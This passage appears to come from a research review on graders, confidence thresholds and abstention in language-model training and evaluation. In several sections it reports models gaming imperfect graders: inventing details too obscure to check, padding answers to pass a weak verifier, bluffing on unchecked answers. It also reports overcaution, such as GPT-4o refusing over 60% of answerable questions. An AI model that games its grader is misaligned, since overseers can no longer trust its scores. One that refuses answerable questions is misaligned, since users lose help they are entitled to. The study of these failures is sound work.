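A model trained with Binary RAR could exploit its grader by inventing details too obscure for the retrieved passages to contradict. However, Chen, Asai and colleagues evaluated the model with a stricter test, which counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it. The share of false claims in biographies still fell sharply by that test, so the model can't have relied mainly on inventing such details.

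A factuality score can also improve because a model says less. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), models had to explain their decisions using the facts in a written policy. Measured factual errors fell during training, but largely because the outputs became shorter, with fewer statements that could be wrong. The researchers concluded that factuality had not improved and might have got worse.

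*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured padding with an exact grader. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give reasons for decisions under rules written as code, so a program could check whether each reason mattered. They then trained the model with deliberately weakened graders while measuring its performance with the exact one. In every repeat, training with a grader that checked only whether the reasons were sufficient led to a lower exact score than training on the exact reward. The model padded its answers, and on further tests the overall F1 score did not reveal the padding. A developer who tracks only F1 could therefore miss the same problem in biographies.

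Models that grade mathematics can also end up rewarding wrong answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers trained a model with a small fine-tuned grader and used GPT-4o to check the trained model's answers to 1,000 questions at each checkpoint. The two graders' scores stayed close for about 450 training iterations, then diverged, with GPT-4o's score falling steeply towards the end. In the same comparison, the rule-based grader's scores stayed close to GPT-4o's.

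The most direct test of grader quality is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used lists of criteria to grade medical and scientific answers. Of the two graders, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgements and gpt-oss-120b on 92%. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The gap was smaller with gpt-oss-120b, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the criteria that this grader newly marked as met.

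In an extreme case, the grader doesn't check one type of answer. *Honesty Is a Race* includes a task in which a model gets the reward for declaring a program correct, whether or not it is. If the model says the program is wrong, it has to supply an example that the grader can check. For the unchecked answer, s is zero, so bluffing is always rewarded. Models that were better at finding examples bluffed less, which suggests that making the honest answer easier to produce can reduce exploitation even when the grader stays the same.

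### Exact matching and the choice of a confidence rule

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied what happens when a grader rejects correct answers because their wording differs from the reference. They kept the answers fixed and did not train an answering model. They compared a model's stated confidence with rescaled versions of it using the Brier score, here an average squared error where lower is better.

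They used exact-match labels to choose the best version, then tested the choices on 141 other answers. The chosen versions scored 0.239 better than the stated confidence when graded by exact match, but 0.103 worse when graded by human labels. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones.

For one of these answers, which was correct, the model's stated confidence was 1.00 and the rescaled confidence was 0.72. With the right label, the squared errors are 0 and 0.08, so the stated confidence is better. Exact match labels the answer wrong, which changes the errors to 1 and 0.52 and reverses the ranking. Whenever exact match rejects a correct answer, the rule that gave the answer lower confidence gets the smaller error.

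With a threshold of 0.8, the chosen versions would have withheld 57.4 more correct answers per 100 but only 7.8 more wrong ones. The effect was much weaker in a repeat with new questions, where stated confidence did better under the human labels by only 0.017, within the range of chance. So exact match can reverse the ranking, but the loss in the first test may have been unusually large.

The same errors would distort training. A model rewarded with a Brier score learns to report the probability that the grader will accept its answer. If the model is 90% sure of an answer and exact match rejects 42% of correct answers, it earns the highest expected reward by reporting a confidence of about 0.52. A developer who withholds answers with confidence below 0.8 would then withhold that answer.

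With a ternary reward that sets the threshold at 0.5, the same rejection rate raises it to 0.86. Feng and colleagues estimated that exact match rejected 82% of the correct answers in a later set from five systems. At that rate, abstaining would always be the best choice. False rejections may therefore explain why Wei and colleagues' model almost stopped answering when they replaced its judge with a rule-based check, though they don't report how many correct answers the check rejected.

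### Strict graders and partial credit

An instruction to be strict can have a similar effect. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested language models as graders of university programming exams. This too was mainly an evaluation study. They later fine-tuned some of the graders but did not use the grades to train any model to answer questions.

In the first exam, two people had marked each of 570 students' work out of 35, and their marks differed by 2.61 points on average. The models received a marking scheme that gave partial credit. The researchers then added a short preamble telling the models to award the minimum defensible score and "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

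With the preamble, 14 of 17 open models had average errors of at least 8 points, and three gave nearly every student zero. The two instructions to withhold credit caused the damage, and calling the grader "fair" instead of "harsh" didn't prevent it. GPT-5.5 was less affected, although its average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points.

Some graders appeared to follow both instructions at once. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions that scored zero had a written explanation that listed partial credit. But a conflict between the instructions can't fully explain the collapse, because removing the breakdown of marks made it worse in all five model families tested.

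On a second exam, with 1,038 students, the preamble made ten of the open models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most of the models had been marking that exam too generously, so the extra strictness cancelled part of their error. An instruction that improves a grader on one task may therefore not improve it on another.

This matters for partial answers because they need partial credit. A grader that gives zero to an unfinished program would give three correct lines followed by "Unsure from here" the same score as a program that is wrong throughout. Fine-tuning made the exam graders much more stable. After training on about 3,900 human-marked examples from both exams, the average error of five small models changed by at most 0.32 points when they were prompted to grade harshly.

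### Which defences help

Adding a second grader can catch more false claims. Suppose two graders each catch 60% of false claims and reject 5% of true ones, and a claim passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, together they catch 84% of false claims and reject about 10% of true ones, which moves the threshold from 0.64 to 0.79, much closer to the intended 0.75. If they make the same errors, the threshold stays at 0.64. Feng and colleagues similarly note that averaging several verdicts reduces random variation but does not remove errors the graders share.

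Wei and colleagues also used three different models to re-score their trained model. Its score, correct answers minus wrong ones, ranged from 35.6 to 39.7, so the improvement did not depend on any one judge. All three judges may still have made some of the same errors.

Retrieval can correct errors that graders share because their references are incomplete. Feng and colleagues' grader, FactForm, accepts answers that match a reference and checks the others against Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so the wording of an answer can't influence which evidence it finds. FactForm's average error was 0.082 on correct answers and 0.073 on wrong ones, compared with 0.198 and 0.027 for a judge that saw only the references. With t at 0.75, the formula gives an actual threshold of about 0.80 if FactForm supplies the reward and 0.93 if the reference-only judge does. But the researchers tested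 FactForm only on finished short answers, so nobody knows how accurate it would be if a model were trained on its grades. It was also less accurate than the reference-only judge on answers that the dataset's reference-based labels had marked correct.

Checking every claim this way is expensive during training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro label claims using web search, then trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to predict Gemini's labels. During training, the model chooses whether to keep, retract or correct a doubtful claim, and the probes score the result about 90 times more cheaply than Gemini. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so training can't raise the reward by changing the signals inside that copy. The model could still learn wording that misleads the probes, and the probes may copy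 Gemini's mistakes.

Dropping labels that the grader is unsure about skews the training data, because the dropped cases are not a random sample. In tests of earlier graders, Feng and colleagues found that 79% to 89% of answers marked "cannot judge" were correct, so discarding them would mostly remove correct answers from training. Binary RAR drops prompts with fewer than three web pages, which probably removes many obscure subjects, on which a model most needs to learn when to withhold. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues dropped preference pairs whose correctness differed by 10 percentage points or less, but the trained model's answers still became less helpful.

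An audit by hand can measure s and f directly, but it has to include claims on which the graders agree, because an audit of disagreements alone would miss every error the graders share. Feng and colleagues had people label all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with any of three other judges, plus 233 chosen at random from the remaining 831. *Wrong the Same Way* recommends also checking whether the wrong answers a grader accepts are ones the model already gives to many prompts, since training can spread these.

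With estimates of s and f, a developer can adjust the penalty. To get an actual threshold of 0.75, the reward should set t at

0.75 × (s − f) + 1 − s

If a claim is 75% likely to be true, a grader that catches 60% of false claims and rejects 5% of true ones will accept it with probability of about 0.81, so the penalty should be 4.3 instead of 3. For a grader that catches 90% and rejects 20%, the probability is about 0.63, and the penalty should be 1.7. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a related correction in mathematics. A language model reviews answers that a rule-based check has rejected, and the researchers use its verdicts to estimate the rate of false rejections and correct the training updates.

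A single penalty can correct only errors that are equally likely for every claim. If the grader misses most false statements about an artist's influences, a penalty high enough to discourage them would also make the model withhold dates it is fairly sure of. Estimates of the grader's error rates also go out of date as the model changes what it writes. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, an audit after 400 iterations would have found few problems with the small grader.

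## Do models withhold the right things, and as much as they are asked to?

Moon told OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to answer factual questions only if it was at least 75% likely to be right. The model declined 88% of 200 questions and got the other 24 wrong. When Moon raised the threshold to 90%, the model declined slightly fewer questions, 86%.

A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model withholds the answers it should, or that it adjusts to the threshold in its instructions. A model can do one well and the other badly, so evaluators have to measure them separately.

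### Offering the option and raising the threshold

Moon's main tests used 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3). Each family had one checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference training and one at release. The prompt stated the threshold using the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks.

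A second version of the prompt added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often models abstained on 500 short factual questions. Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 are larger models that Moon tested separately.

| Model and prompt | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints, rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
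| Same, with the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B, rule only | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Same, with the added line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4, rule only | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Same, with the added line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires models to abstain more often at a higher threshold.

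Abstention rose little or not at all even where it had plenty of room to rise, so the limited room above 93% probably isn't the whole explanation. It didn't rise under the rule alone, and it rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line.

Other changes in wording also mattered more than the threshold. When Moon expressed the 0.75 threshold as a three-point penalty, the checkpoints abstained on 24% of questions; with two paraphrases, they abstained on 35% and 10%. They abstained on 55% when the prompt gave no threshold but allowed the model to say "I don't know". Adding a request for short replies to the rule lowered abstention to 9%, so the "I abstain" line probably works by naming the option rather than by restricting the format.

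### Checking decisions for consistency

A model follows a stated threshold if it answers exactly when the probability it assigns to being right is above the threshold. Nobody can observe that probability directly, but consistency across thresholds is easy to check. For example, if a model declines to say where the artist from the first section studied when the threshold is 0.5, it should also decline when the threshold is 0.9.

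Moon compared each checkpoint's decisions at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. Under the rule alone, decisions broke this requirement on an average of 13.5% of questions, from 1.4% for one checkpoint to 40.1% for the released OLMo 3. A model that kept the same estimate of its chance of being right, and followed the rule, could not make such decisions. But stating a threshold in the prompt might change the model's confidence, and small changes in a prompt can flip close decisions, so these figures aren't exact failure rates.

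With the "I abstain" line, the models broke the requirement on at most 7.6% of questions, mainly because they declined to answer nearly all of them. A model would do the same if it followed the rule but greatly underestimated its chance of being right, putting it below 50% on nearly every question.

### Supplying the probability

Moon then gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, in case they had failed only because they couldn't estimate it. Each prompt contained the model's own answer to a question, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, and the model had to decide whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. It should withhold the answer at both thresholds if the probability is 20%, and give it at both if the probability is 95%.

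When the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the model's probability of giving the answer should drop only in cases where the decision should change. The score is the average drop in those cases minus the average drop in the others. A model that applied the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

A model that shifts gradually from withholding to answering as the stated probability rises also gets a low score, even if the shift is centred near the right point. Moon therefore estimated each model's switch point, the stated probability at which it was equally likely to give or withhold the answer. For the released OLMo 3, the switch points were 0.55, 0.64 and 0.68 for thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They rose with the threshold, but only about a third as much as they should have. Tülu 3's switch points fell as the threshold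 rose. The results are harder to interpret for Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, because their decisions depended about as much on their own judgement of the answer as on the stated probability.

When Moon removed the question and answer and posed the same choice in the abstract, the average score rose to 0.182, and the three Tülu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. The models could partly apply the rule, but hardly did when shown their own answers. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31 even with their own answers shown, though on only 20 questions. But both barely changed how often they abstained when they had to estimate the probability themselves, as the table above shows.

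### Frontier models with a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues ran a similar test on four frontier models, using short factual questions from SimpleQA, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose. The table first shows each model's ordinary behaviour. These shares are calculated from the model's published accuracy and its score with a one-point penalty per error, so each may be off by about a percentage point. The last two columns give the average score per question with a 9-point penalty per error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.9.

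| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score if it ignored the rule | Score with the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | −1.8 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | −3.5 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | −3.7 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | −2.3 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule improved every model's score, most of all for Grok 4 and GPT-5. But all four still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. If a model answers a share q of the questions and gets a share a of those right, its score with this penalty is

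q × (10a − 9)

Gemini's score of −1.50 therefore means that a = 0.9 − 0.15/q, which is at most 75%. The same calculation gives at most 77% for GPT-5, 78% for Grok 4 and 80% for Claude. They were supposed to answer only when they were at least 90% likely to be right, so all four answered too often.

When Claude was allowed to abstain, it chose fairly well which questions to skip. When the prompt told it never to abstain, its correct answers rose from 37% to 46% of all questions. Assuming it then answered every question, it got about 27% of the previously skipped ones right, compared with 55% of those it had chosen to answer.

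Moon gave the four released open models 200 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA. With the same penalty, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 scored between −6.2 and −7.3, and none of the four abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. The two tests used different questions and graders, and the models differ in both size and training, so it isn't clear why the frontier models responded to the threshold and the small ones didn't. Frontier models can also be too cautious. In another study that Moon summarises, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

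Kalai and colleagues published their results in May 2026, and all four developers have released newer models since. Some later figures come from AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test that penalises errors but not abstentions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Live in the Future, an undated blog that cites the *Nature* paper, gives rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The blog also gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, which implies that the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%.

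The blog reports an accuracy of "about 57%" for the other two models. If that is right, Claude got about 15% of questions wrong and left about 28% unanswered, while Gemini got about a fifth wrong and left about a fifth unanswered. But the accuracy figures may be wrong, because 57 is also both models' score on a different index in the same table. The blog's ratio of errors to correct answers is certainly unreliable, because it divides percentages of different totals. The blog gives a ratio of 1.51 for GPT-5.5, but its own figures imply about 0.65. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates are at best a rough guide to how differently frontier models behaved in the first half of 2026.

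### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program can also apply the threshold. In Moon's version, the model answers every question, then judges in a new chat whether its answer is correct. The probability it assigns to "True", called P(True), is often too high, so Moon used labelled answers to convert it into a realistic probability that the answer is correct. The program shows the answer only if that probability is above the threshold.

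The table compares this external threshold with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The penalty for an error is 1, 3 or 9 points, depending on the threshold. Withholding every wrong answer and no right ones would score 47 points per 100 questions at every threshold.

| Threshold and method | Questions answered | Right when answering | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
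| 0.5, "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | 5 |
| 0.5, external | 46% | 71% | 18 |
| 0.75, "I abstain" line | 9% | 84% | 3 |
| 0.75, external | 17% | 82% | 5 |
| 0.9, "I abstain" line | 8% | 81% | −5 |
| 0.9, external | 4% | 89% | 1 |

The external threshold is clearly better at 0.5, where it lets the model answer more than six times as many questions. At 0.75, the difference could be due to chance.

With the "I abstain" line, the models chose quite well which questions to answer. They got more than 80% of those right, although they could answer only 47% of all the questions correctly. When Moon selected the same number of answers by P(True) instead, accuracy was only 2 to 4 points higher, a difference that could again be due to chance. At a threshold of 0.5, then, these models' main fault was answering too few questions.

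Under the rule alone, the evidence on selection is mixed. On average, the checkpoints withheld about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than a ranking by P(True) would have. But individual checkpoints ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more, and the result changed with the grader. Many of these abstentions were long replies with no answer and no statement of abstention, and the graders counted them differently.

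### Guarantees from labelled answers

Some developers would prefer to limit the share of displayed answers that are wrong, say to 10%, rather than set a penalty for each error. They can find a cut-off that meets the limit by counting, for each possible cut-off, the errors among the labelled answers that pass it. Because a small sample may contain few errors by luck, they compare the limit with the upper end of a confidence interval for the error rate rather than the observed rate.

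If n answers pass and none is wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most r when

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

A 10% limit on the error rate therefore requires at least 29 passing answers, even if none is wrong. If 4 of 50 passing answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 8%, but the upper end of the confidence interval is about 17%. With 40 wrong out of 500, the observed rate is the same and the upper end is just over 10%, which still misses the limit. The developer then chooses the cut-off that lets through the most answers while keeping the upper end within the limit. Trying many cut-offs makes it more likely that one meets the limit by chance, so the developer has to widen the intervals or test the cut-offs in a fixed order, strictest first, and stop at the first failure.

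This guarantee covers the share of displayed answers that are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that some other methods instead limit the chance of showing a wrong answer to any given question, which is a weaker guarantee. For example, a system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those answers wrong is wrong on only 5% of all questions.

This guarantee, like the earlier one for separate claims, holds only if new questions resemble the labelled ones. If no cut-off meets the limit, the system has to withhold everything.

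### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also tried to train the released OLMo 3 to follow a stated threshold. The training data contained 2,276 trivia questions, each with four prompts: no rule, an instruction never to abstain, a threshold of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.9. When the prompt gave a threshold, the training answer was the model's own answer if its estimated chance of being right was above that threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. A second version used four thresholds (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). The table shows the share of 1,000 test questions that each version answered. The last column gives the share answered under the external threshold, the rule used to choose the training answers.

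| Stated threshold | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | External threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The model trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, so it hadn't learned that a lower threshold calls for more answers. The version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, including at thresholds it had not seen in training. But at those unseen thresholds, its decisions matched the rule for a neighbouring trained threshold at least as well as the intended rule. It also abstained more often than its training answers did, and at 0.75 it did no better than always abstaining. Moon trained this version only once, and on more examples than the first, so the improvement may come partly from the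 extra training.

The models' learned behavior also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question made both versions answer about 93% of questions instead of 5% or fewer. A developer who tested only the original prompt would have thought the model was very careful.

Training the model to state its confidence worked no better. Two of the three trained versions gave a confidence of 29% for nearly every answer. Both methods did better on Qwen2.5 7B, where the model trained to abstain scored about 9 points per 100 questions at a threshold it hadn't been trained on, compared with −5 before training. This was a single run, but it shows that the failure on OLMo 3 isn't universal. The external threshold scored about 4 points per 100 on OLMo 3 at 0.75, though it did worse than always abstaining with only 100 labelled answers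 and needed 200 to do better.

### Training the model or training a checker

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares reinforcement learning on the answering model with training a separate checker. All methods started from Qwen3 14B. The reinforcement learning runs used the reward described earlier, in which the threshold sets the penalty for an error, and included the threshold in the prompt. The checker learned to predict whether an answer was correct from 8,000 of the original model's answers, labelled right or wrong. A program then showed the answer if the predicted probability was above the threshold. A simpler filter applied the same rule to the original model's P(True), adjusted using 500 labelled answers.

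The researchers trained on TriviaQA questions and tested on other TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, which consists of questions that people typed into Google. The table shows results averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning. The last column shows whether the average score was higher than the score for always abstaining.

| Method and questions | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Better than always abstaining |
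|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, original model with the threshold in its prompt | 45.3% | 34.1% | 20.6% | No |
| TriviaQA, best of four reinforcement learning setups | 21.5% | 6.1% | 72.4% | Slightly |
| TriviaQA, P(True) filter | 15.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% | Yes |
| TriviaQA, trained checker | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% | Yes |
| NQ-Open, original model with the threshold in its prompt | 14.8% | 42.3% | 42.9% | No |
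| NQ-Open, best of four reinforcement learning setups | 5.1% | 4.9% | 90.0% | No |
| NQ-Open, P(True) filter | 3.9% | 6.8% | 89.3% | No |
| NQ-Open, trained checker | 5.4% | 4.1% | 90.5% | No |

On TriviaQA, the checker showed about 11 more correct answers per 100 questions than the P(True) filter, with about the same number of errors. Most of the extra answers came at the 0.85 threshold, where the filter showed only two of 2,000 answers. As a control, fitting a simple curve to P(True) with the same 8,000 labels brought no improvement. The checker therefore did better because it learned to recognise correct answers from the question and answer themselves, not just because it had more labels.

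All four reinforcement learning setups greatly reduced errors compared with the original model, but their results varied too much between runs to show which was best. When the stated threshold was raised from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions answered fell by only about 2 percentage points. The change was almost the same in a control whose reward did not depend on the stated threshold.

The researchers partly explain this by noting that if all the sampled responses to a question are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the change cancels out when training compares the rewards. The runs were also short, with 504 questions each, so longer training might have worked better. In the Reinforced Hesitation experiments, separate models for each penalty did better at high penalties than a single model with a program filtering its answers by stated confidence.

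### Does abstention carry over to other questions?

Every trained method abstained much more often on NQ-Open than on TriviaQA, which makes sense because Qwen3 14B knew fewer of the NQ-Open answers. But the methods still didn't abstain enough. Of the answers the checker showed, 14.5% were wrong on TriviaQA and 43.0% were wrong on NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.85, at most about 15% of the checker's NQ-Open answers should have been wrong, but 34% were.

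The checker still ranked the NQ-Open answers better than P(True) did, scoring a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 65% for P(True). Its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones carried over to the new questions better than its probabilities did. A developer might therefore fix much of the problem by labelling some of those questions and resetting the cut-off.

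Some of the apparent failure also comes from grading by exact match. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that the grader had marked wrong were right. With these corrections, the checker's score on NQ-Open rose to just below zero, so the results don't rule out that the checker did as well as always abstaining, or slightly better.

Moon found that an external threshold transferred better from PopQA to TriviaQA than the reverse. With the threshold adjusted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the model answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75, got only about half of those right, and lost 26 points per 100 questions. A threshold adjusted on PopQA was too strict for TriviaQA but still useful. At 0.5 it scored 28 points per 100 questions, compared with 8 for the "I abstain" line. A developer who can't label the new questions is therefore safer using labels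 from harder questions than from easier ones, though these two datasets also differ in subject.

All of these tests go from one set of short factual questions to another. Going from trivia to mathematics or medicine is a bigger change, because the signs of a wrong answer may differ. R-Tuning's uneven results on new topics also suggest that developers should test a model's abstention separately in each field where they plan to use it.

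### Withholding answers when the documents are flawed

A model that answers from supplied documents also has to detect when they don't support an answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models had answered correctly and used language models to introduce flaws into the question or the documents. For example, a document might give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, or a question might ask for a city's average income when the document lists only two salaries.

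Other flaws included ambiguous wording, missing facts, false premises and requests for an opinion. Some were mild enough that the model should still answer. For the rest, it had to refuse and choose the right reason from a list, and a refusal with the wrong reason counted as a failure. An expert accepted 93% of the sampled single-document cases and 88% of the sampled multi-document cases.

Claude Sonnet 4 did best with single documents, refusing for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for a refusal. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

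GPT-4o again refused often without judging well when to refuse. With single documents, it missed only 4.3% of necessary refusals, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones. When models gave the wrong reason for refusing, they often said that information was missing when the real problem was ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. A user told this might look for another document when the question needed rewording.

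Larger models weren't reliably better at refusing, and letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 4,096 tokens improved its refusals by less than one percentage point. Preference training helped more. At every size of OLMo 2 tested, the version trained with DPO refused more accurately than the version with only supervised fine-tuning, and at 7 billion parameters it was more than three times as accurate.

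The prompt in RefusalBench presents refusal as an option by listing the possible reasons for it. Models may refuse less often without such a list. In Mohammadi's pilot, models filled most of the gaps in their material until an instruction not to was added.
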